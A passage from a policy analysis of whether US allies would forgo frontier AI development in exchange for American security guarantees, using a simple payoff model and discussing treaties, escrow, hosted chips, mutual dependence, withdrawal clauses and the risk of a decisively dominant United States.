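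Doubt can also raise *F*. As *p*₁ falls, an ally that expects to fight alone has more use for AI it controls, for example to defend its networks or guide its drones. Suppose doubt lowers *p*₁ from 0.8 to 0.4 and *p*₀ from 0.3 to 0. Complying would add 40, which is enough if *F* is still 30. But if doubt has also raised *F* to 45, the ally refuses. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* predicts that American pressure will speed up European efforts to replace American technology, which would raise *F*, though it is unclear by how much, since allies' AI budgets are still small.

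### Frightened allies may pay more

Since 2025, several allies have paid more when they were less sure of American help. Kiratli judges in *What Americans really think when European allies don't cooperate* that Trump's threats "partially paid off" in the 5 per cent pledge.

The EU's July 2025 trade deal fits the same pattern. Fortune (2025) concluded that Europeans would rather accept the costs and praise Trump than lose America.

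Fear can make an ally more willing to give up frontier AI in two ways. It lowers *p*₀, and if *p*₁ doesn't fall too, the reward for complying grows. It can also raise *V*, because an ally that thinks war is likely will value even a small improvement in its chance of getting help. If *V* were 300 instead of 100, the distrusted guarantee in the table would add 30, just enough for the ally to accept.

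Allies could withdraw most of these concessions, however. The EU can buy less American gas if Washington breaks the deal, but an ally that closed its frontier laboratories could not easily reopen them. An ally that makes concessions out of fear also has a reason to become less dependent on the United States before the next demand. Sabine Weyand, a senior EU trade official quoted in International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *EU Security Concerns and the U.S.-EU Trade Deal* (2025), said Europe was "paying the price" for ignoring the warning of Trump's first term, and hoped it would not go back to sleep.

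Allies may also become less afraid of losing American protection. Friedman and Graefrath think that Europe outmanoeuvred Trump. A government that agrees with them would expect most American troops to stay whatever it does, so it would put *p*₀ close to *p*₁ and offer less next time.

### Coercion without trust

The United States might not need to offer anything. Leicht estimates that an allied frontier project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips over four years, and Washington could refuse to export them. In the interview with Reed, Leicht adds that the project would probably need American coding agents (AI systems that write software) to get started, and that Washington could retaliate with tariffs or by withholding intelligence. Europe is just as dependent on the United States in other areas. According to ECFR, three American companies provide 70 per cent of its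 cloud computing infrastructure. CSIS suggests that Washington could ask such companies to cut off Denmark in a confrontation over Greenland.

A chip embargo would reduce *F* directly, since a frontier programme without chips is worth very little. The ally could reject the American offer and still end up without frontier AI, whether or not it trusted the United States to defend it. This seriously weakens the premise that nothing else makes up for lost trust.

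Allies have some ways to resist. Leicht suggests that they answer an embargo by withholding what American chipmakers need, such as ASML's machines, and hopes that Nvidia, which wants more customers, would lobby for them. The EU also has a law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, that lets it retaliate against economic pressure. CSIS notes that the EU has never used it, and that using it would require the agreement of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

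ECFR believes that military dependence helped deter the EU from retaliating against American tariffs in 2025. If so, doubt about protection could make technological coercion harder, because a government that no longer expects American help in a war has one less reason to give way over chips.

An embargo would also achieve less than an agreement. It could stop France from assembling 3 million chips, but it couldn't make France admit inspectors or help enforce limits on anyone else. Most proposals for controlling frontier AI need that kind of cooperation.

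### Most allies have little to give up

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the AI rules of 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the EU. No company based in any of them has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere are both below it. A ban on training above that threshold would therefore not require these countries to give up anything they have today.

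Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that followed this advice could give up frontier training and lose almost nothing. *F* might even be negative, because a state-funded laboratory would probably lose money for years. The ally would then accept even a poor offer from a protector it barely trusted.

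An ally with no frontier programme still gives up the option to start one later. If there is a one-in-five chance that it will one day badly need a programme, and the programme would then be worth 150, the option is worth 30, the value of *F* in the example. After the shutdown in June, some governments probably rate that chance higher than they used to.

But the option loses value quickly. Leicht told Reed that the $500 billion cost of an allied project would grow by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, reaching around $900 billion after two years. Leicht also doubts that any treasury would pay its share even at today's cost. For most allies, then, *F* is probably low, and doubt about American protection is not the main obstacle to a deal. But a deal would be worth little to the United States if the countries giving up frontier AI were not going to build it anyway.

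### A new president may restore trust

If allies blame Trump rather than the United States, *p*₁ could recover after January 2029. But an ally that expects this has a good reason to wait for the next president before signing.

An ally that gave up frontier AI would also need the promise of protection to last as long as its restraint. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, after the United States and Britain had worked hard to assure its leader, Muammar Qaddafi, that they would not then attack him. Eight years later, as Pauly recounts, American and British air power helped to topple him. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a 2015 agreement, from which the United States later withdrew. Allies can expect better treatment than Libya or Iran, and a civil war had given the United States new reasons to act in Libya. But in both cases a later US decision undid much of what the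 other side had received, and Libya could not easily take back its concession.

ECFR doubts that a new president would end Europe's problems with American technology, because Joe Biden limited chip exports to some EU members without seeking anything in return.

### Allies may want restraint for safety's sake

A government that fears superintelligence might give up frontier AI without getting anything in return. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to show that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. This challenges the common view that each state gains by racing ahead, even if all of them would be better off stopping together.

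This is a better reason to join a general ban than to accept a limit that applies only to allies. Suppose an ally values a worldwide halt at 40, but its own abstention at only 2, because the United States and China would carry on. These gains count towards *B*. If the ally distrusts the guarantee and values it at only 10, and *F* is 30, it would join the worldwide halt, which offers 50 in total (40 + 10), but refuse to stop alone, which offers only 12 (2 + 10).

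An ally that stopped developing frontier AI on its own could even become less secure. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, it would have no recourse if a patron with superintelligence violated its sovereignty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the United States could reassure other countries, says foreign governments might be extremely concerned if only the United States had AI that outperformed people at most mental work.

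The nuclear bargain carried less of this risk because the United States still needed West German soldiers and bases after West Germany gave up the bomb. If American AI became good enough to replace what allies contribute, the United States would have less reason to defend them, and *p*₁ would fall even for an ally that had done everything the United States asked. The allies most worried about safety would therefore have to trust the United States to limit its own AI as well as to defend them.

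### Chinese models as an outside option

An ally that refuses the American offer, or loses what it was promised, can fall back on open-weight Chinese models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023.

This fallback reduces both sides of the condition. If access to American models is worth 20 to an ally and free Chinese models would provide 15 of that, an American promise of access adds only 5 to *B*. A national programme is also worth less when a good alternative is free, a point Brookings makes about spending heavily on yet another general-purpose model. Many allies may therefore neither sign an agreement nor build a frontier model.

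Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race With China* (2026) reported in August that Washington was preparing to exclude countries from its AI coalition if they also joined China's. China had launched its coalition, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the month before with 29 members, and Kazakhstan had joined both. According to Brookings, the State Department's draft letter bars partners from joining "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Since the letter doesn't name China, the rule might also cover a joint AI project by Europe, Japan and South Korea. Nobody outside the department knew whether officials would send it. Either way, companies can download a Chinese model without their government joining China's organization.

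Forethought thinks middle powers need a credible threat to side with China if the United States denies them frontier AI, which ultimately means threatening to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. It admits this is well outside what governments would consider today. The threat would be especially hard to believe from Japan or South Korea, because American forces help protect both from China. Chinese models can replace American ones for office work without increasing *V*.

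### Poland, France, South Korea and Canada

Poland would probably accept, but its consent would remove no rival from the frontier because it has no frontier developer to close. It borders Russia, so *V* is high and even a small increase in the chance of American help is worth a lot. It also has some reason to think that Washington rewards cooperation. The Washington Examiner's 2025 opinion piece *Trump deserves credit for NATO spending boosts* observes that Trump's reassurances have gone especially to high-spending allies near Russia. The American soldiers who stayed in Texas in May 2026 weaken that case. Poles have also experienced the risks of technological dependence. Starlink's owner, Elon Musk, told Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, "Be quiet, small man," after Sikorski suggested that Ukraine might look for an alternative to the satellite service.

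France would probably refuse the offer, and might well have refused it before Trump. It has its own nuclear weapons, so American protection is worth less to it, and it has built much of its defence policy on not depending on Washington. It also has Mistral, although Brookings points out that the company increasingly relies on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. The United States could therefore do more to stop a French frontier programme by withholding chips than by promising to defend France. France might accept a limit of 10²⁶ operations for now, because Mistral is still below it.

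Doubt about protection matters most in South Korea, where both *V* and *F* are substantial. The country faces a nuclear-armed neighbour, and its public still has considerable confidence in the American guarantee. It is also a serious AI developer, with eight notable models in 2025 against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones, according to its science ministry, quoted by Brookings. Whether Seoul would agree to stay below the frontier might therefore depend on whether it believed a promise of better protection. Leicht thinks South Korea is unlikely to join an allied frontier project because it needs security guarantees, which suggests that American protection already restrains it to some extent. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) gives South Korea as an example of a country that keeps its options open by delaying, hedging and siding with a great power only on some issues. Seoul would probably do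 the same here, agreeing in principle but keeping its national models while it waited for Washington to deliver.

Offering protection would get the United States almost nothing from Canada. The United States would have to defend Canada against an outside attack for its own safety, so *p*₁ and *p*₀ are both high and nearly equal. Canadians are more worried about pressure from the United States itself, which no American guarantee covers. Leicht expects Canada to be among the most likely members of an allied frontier project, along with the EU and Australia. Canada might still give up on joining in return for reliable access to American models or lower tariffs, or because the United States refused to sell it the chips the project would need.

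## Making an inducement hold when the promise is doubted

If allies won't close their AI laboratories on a president's promise of protection alone, Washington can try to make breaking that promise damaging to its own interests. *Demonstrating Restraint* divides the costs a state can take on for this purpose into four types, according to when the state incurs them and whether keeping the promise changes them.

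| Type of cost | When Washington pays | Example in a bargain over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A law or treaty; a public guarantee of access; reliance on an ally's supplies |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Money or chips delivered in advance; a model it can't take back |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of bases and data centres on allied soil |
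| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets in escrow |

If a future president would gain 50 by breaking the promise, spending 20 today does not change that gain, but a penalty of 60 for breaking it would outweigh the gain. (All the numbers in this section are invented.) Sunk and instalment costs mainly signal what Washington wants, and even that signal is unreliable. A president who plans to break the promise may incur them too, because closing the ally's laboratories is worth just as much to that president as to one who plans to keep it.

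*Demonstrating Restraint* is about reassuring rivals who fear an American attack. Allies mostly fear neglect, and they have an advantage over rivals because they can often keep what Washington has already given them.

### Treaties and Congress

South Korea's 2025 deal was set out in a fact sheet, and Trump threatened to reopen part of it in a single post. A treaty on AI restraint would be harder to drop, because it would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate and so would have supporters in both parties. But presidents have ended ratified treaties on their own. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. Members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court threw out the case without deciding whether he had the power to end the treaty.

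In 2023, Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without congressional approval. The law, Section 1250A, also forbids spending money on a withdrawal, as Al-Monitor (2026) notes. But the Justice Department had concluded in 2020 that the president alone decides whether to leave a treaty and that Congress may not interfere. The Congressional Research Service says in *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) that no court precedent directly settles the question, and that no other statute bars a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally. Japan, South Korea and Australia therefore have no equivalent protection.

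Someone would also have to sue. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026) summarises a meeting where lawyers and congressional staff looked for parties with the right to do so. They came up with the Americans NATO employs directly (perhaps fewer than 100), the state of Virginia, and arms companies with NATO contracts, which are reluctant to fight this administration. Congress had considered authorising a lawsuit in the 2023 law, but dropped the language to get the rest passed. *The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law*, from the Polish research institute PISM, calls the protection incomplete because Congress removed a provision.

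The Congress that sits from January 2027 could fill part of this gap without Trump's signature. Under one theory the lawyers discussed, the House could authorise its own suit by a simple resolution and argue that a withdrawal would spend money in a way Congress had forbidden. Passing new laws would be harder because Trump can veto them. The NATO Shield Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in September 2026, would end any withdrawal after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu, 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill*). If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

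None of this addresses what allied governments reportedly worry about more than a formal exit. According to Brookings, they fear that the United States might stay in NATO but make it useless by leaving posts empty, blocking exercises or preventing a European response to Russia. Because the treaty requires so little, an administration could do most of this while obeying a court order to remain a member.

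Limits on troop cuts are more useful to an ally because they protect forces that would matter on the first day of a war. But the existing floor of 76,000 troops in Europe applies to funds for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, as Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) points out. Congress has to renew the floor every year, so the floor can't support a twenty-year bargain.

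Congress could write a longer one into the annual defence bill, which is difficult to block. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. But such a law would limit a president's flexibility. A president who needed those soldiers for a war over Taiwan would have to get round it first, which would hardly reassure people in Tokyo.

### A guarantee of access to American models

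Reiners argues that Washington should reassure Europeans by guaranteeing their access to American AI. Chavez (2026) explains in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that a US sanctions order overrides any conflicting contract, so only the government, not an AI company, can give that guarantee. Even a contract with the government might not be enough, because American courts generally don't hold it liable under its contracts for "public and general" acts it takes as a sovereign.

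Chavez therefore proposes rules for when Washington may cut off an ally. Washington would need a specific reason, such as the diversion of technology to banned users, a serious security breach or the theft of model weights. Except in true emergencies, the ally would get notice and a chance to fix the problem. Hospitals and other essential services would keep running even during a cut-off. If the concern was about a model rather than a country, Washington would have to choose the narrowest restriction that addressed it.

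The June 2026 order would probably have failed that last test, since it covered every foreigner, including allied cyber defenders. But officials could have called the flaw in Fable's safeguards an emergency, because these rules would still have let them decide what counts as one. A review panel with an allied member would strengthen the guarantee. It would also slow Washington down when a model really was dangerous, and an ally that worries about AI safety should want some kind of off switch.

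Chavez suggests writing the rules into deals under the American AI Exports Program first and later into statute. The powers to cut off access are in permanent law, while a promise to use them sparingly usually rests on an executive order or a policy that the next president can revoke at any time. Repeating the promise in public helps a little. After talks in the spring of 2026, US officials called their promise of chips to the United Arab Emirates "ironclad", so going back on it would now be embarrassing.

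GPS is the precedent that should appeal most to allies. The United States degraded the civilian signal until 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so.

### Payment in advance and escrow

In the previous section's example, an ally's frontier programme was worth 30. If Washington paid 30 in cash before the ally closed anything, the ally could accept even if it did not believe the US promise to defend it. Payment in advance would shift the risk to Washington, which would have to trust the ally not to take the money and start training again. Paying in chips would be worse, since the ally could use them for that training.

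Escrow divides the risk. Washington deposits something valuable with a third party, gets it back if it keeps the promise and loses it if it doesn't. Breaking the promise stops paying when

*R* + *q* × *E* > *G*

where *G* is what Washington would gain by breaking it, *R* is the damage to its reputation, *E* is the deposit and *q* is the chance that the holder really would confiscate it. If *G* is 50, *R* is 20 and *q* is one half, the deposit has to be above 60.

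It is also hard to say when Washington should get its deposit back. If it gets the money back after ten years, a patient government could keep its promise until then and break it afterward. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests depositing computing power, which Washington could go on using. The United States would put many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and run them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its promise.

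### Chips and models on allied soil

An ally could be that host. American companies already build data centres abroad, so this would cost Washington less than locking up cash. The expense of running the sites would be an instalment cost, like the upkeep of a base. The weak point is *q*, because a Polish government that had just lost access to an American model would still want American soldiers in Poland and might not dare to seize an American data centre. Switzerland might be a better holder, though it has less reason to care.

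A copy of the model would be more useful than a hostage, if the ally could keep it running. Washington has good reason to refuse, since anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards or pass the weights on. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on AI hardware, describe a design that might solve this problem, in which a tamper-resistant processor attached to each chip would enforce agreed rules. The ally could run the model in private but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards, and the United States could not take the model back.

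Nobody has built such a system to the standard that rival states would need, and doing so may take several years. An irrevocable copy of a model also becomes outdated. It would easily have met an ally's needs during the 18 days of June 2026, but it would be obsolete after two years of exclusion. The ally would still have to rely on a promise for access to the next model.

### Mutual dependence

In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht wants alliances to rely less on promises. He thinks neither shared values nor strategic logic has protected them from the political quarrels of the day. He would base them on mutual technological leverage, with allies supplying things America needs, such as chipmaking equipment and advanced manufacturing, in return for access to American AI. This would give allies a more conditional assurance than the old arrangement did, but it should survive a change of president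 as long as they keep producing something America wants.

Mutual dependence is probably the most robust device here, because the penalty for breaking the promise doesn't depend on American voters or courts. If Washington cuts off the Netherlands, the Dutch can withhold ASML's machines. But, as Leicht himself says, the United States is trying to build the same industries at home. An ally's leverage would then last only until American companies could replace it, and close cooperation might help them do so. To make the dependence believable, Washington would have to deliberately leave some essential production abroad, which no recent administration has wanted to do.

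Dutch control over ASML is already less secure than it looks. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would make the company follow the same restrictions on China as its American competitors, under threat of US sanctions. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) reports that this would in effect ban sales of new machines to China, which provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and stop the company from servicing machines already there. The White House would have discretion over enforcement, so it might use the sanctions only as a threat. ASML still gives the Netherlands leverage over the United States, but the United States also has leverage over the Netherlands because it can sanction the company.

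The two sides' threats also work at different speeds. Washington can switch off a model in an afternoon. If ASML stopped selling new machines to American customers, their existing ones would keep working, and it might be years before American AI companies ran short of chips. Refusing to service the machines would hurt sooner. Most allies have no company like ASML, so Leicht's advice to them amounts to acquiring something comparable, which is good advice but would take a long time to carry out.

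### More guarantors and smaller steps

An ally that only partly trusts the United States could ask other countries to join the promise. If there is a 50 per cent chance that Washington keeps supplying AI and a 30 per cent chance that a second supplier would step in, the ally has a 65 per cent chance of being supplied (1 − 0.5 × 0.7), provided the two risks are independent. Often they are not. For example, a French model that runs on Nvidia chips is a poor backup against an American embargo.

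The record of joint guarantees is mixed. In 1839 five powers, including Britain and Prussia, guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. When Germany, which by then included Prussia, invaded Belgium in 1914, Britain went to war over it. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014, and the other two had never promised to fight. The number of signatories seems to matter less than what each has promised to do if another defaults. For AI, copies of a model could be stored in Britain, Japan and the United States, with each country obliged to keep supplying the ally if another stopped.

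Splitting the deal into smaller steps limits the damage from a default but doesn't make one less likely. If an ally gives up a programme worth 30 in ten equal stages, and Washington delivers its part after each, the ally never has more than 3 at risk. The ally also learns from the early stages how Washington behaves. But at the last stage, neither side has later stages to lose by defaulting, unless the benefits are ongoing, such as yearly access to new models.

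Keeping an ally's concession reversible is harder. The ally could mothball its largest cluster under inspection and keep its researchers working on models below the limit, so that it could restart. But as the frontier advanced, each year of restraint would make the concession harder to reverse. The ally would need newer chips just to stay equally able to leave the deal, and Washington would be paying to preserve that ability.

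### What an ally may do if Washington defaults

Under treaty law, a serious breach by one side can entitle the other to suspend or end an agreement. A bargain over AI should specify which breaches would allow this, because the parties would otherwise argue about what counts as serious while the ally fell further behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 paper on when such limits should end, proposes an initial term of five years. Any party could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it.

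The four months is roughly how long the fastest large data centre so far took to build, and the paper applies it to a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up with the members. But an ally that Washington has cut off may need to act within days, and it may have no chips. A right to leave is little use to a country that would then wait a year for a data centre, so it should come with something the ally can use at once, such as the escrowed hardware.

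A lawful way out makes signing less risky for the ally. Suppose the agreement is worth 50 to the ally if Washington keeps it and nothing if it doesn't, and the ally gives up a programme worth 30. With no way out, the ally should sign only if it thinks Washington is at least 60 per cent likely to keep its word. If the ally could leave after a default and recover 20 of the 30, the threshold would fall to about 33 per cent. Governments also change their minds about AI quickly, and one that can leave lawfully has less reason to cheat.

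However, every other member can also withdraw under the clause, so each has to wonder whether the rest are preparing to leave, and may start preparing too. "Extraordinary events" can also be interpreted broadly. The United States used a clause of this kind to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea used one to leave the NPT the following year, though many countries still don't recognise its withdrawal. The July 2026 paper would leave the clause out if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

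An ally's complaint against Washington need not end all of the ally's commitments. If the United States cuts off France's access, France could be released from any extra limit it accepted in return, while staying bound by a worldwide ban on superintelligence. If France were released from the ban too, a US-French quarrel over tariffs could give China a reason to leave a safety agreement.

### Promises by an overwhelmingly strong state

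All of these devices work only if the United States continues to care about the penalty. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers what happens if powerful AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way against any country indefinitely. The first difficulty, which the paper calls the power shift problem, is that a penalty that deters the United States today may be trivial to a much richer and stronger one. In the escrow example, if *G* rises from 50 to 500 and nothing else changes, the necessary deposit rises from 60 to 960. An American government that strong might also take the deposit back by force, or use AI to design its own replacement for ASML's machines.

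Its intentions may also change, which the paper calls the type shift problem. In 2023, Marco Rubio sponsored the Senate provision against leaving NATO. In April 2026, as secretary of state, he said Washington would have to re-examine its relations with the alliance, according to Al-Monitor. Nobody has seen how a government behaves when no other country can resist it, so a good record beforehand is weak evidence of what it would do then.

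The United States could fully remove the doubt only by making betrayal impossible. One way would be to build AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and other countries would have to confirm that no secret model existed without the restriction. They would also need to know that the next generation of models, which current ones may help build, would have the same restriction.

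Aarne and Petrie describe a cruder safeguard, in which each bloc of countries could disable much of the others' AI computing. This would give weaker states a way to make the leader slow down or share, but it would also let foreign countries switch off American data centres. Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to bargain early, while they still have military and economic weight.

It is far from clear that such an advantage is possible. To be safe from retaliation, the United States would have to neutralise other countries' nuclear forces, among much else. *Demonstrating Restraint* presents this uncertainty as somewhat encouraging, along with the possibility that rivals might need reassurance only until they caught up. An ally that has forgone frontier AI can't count on catching up, because it has promised not to try. It would have to hope that someone else caught up, or insist from the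 start that the limits it accepts apply to the United States too.
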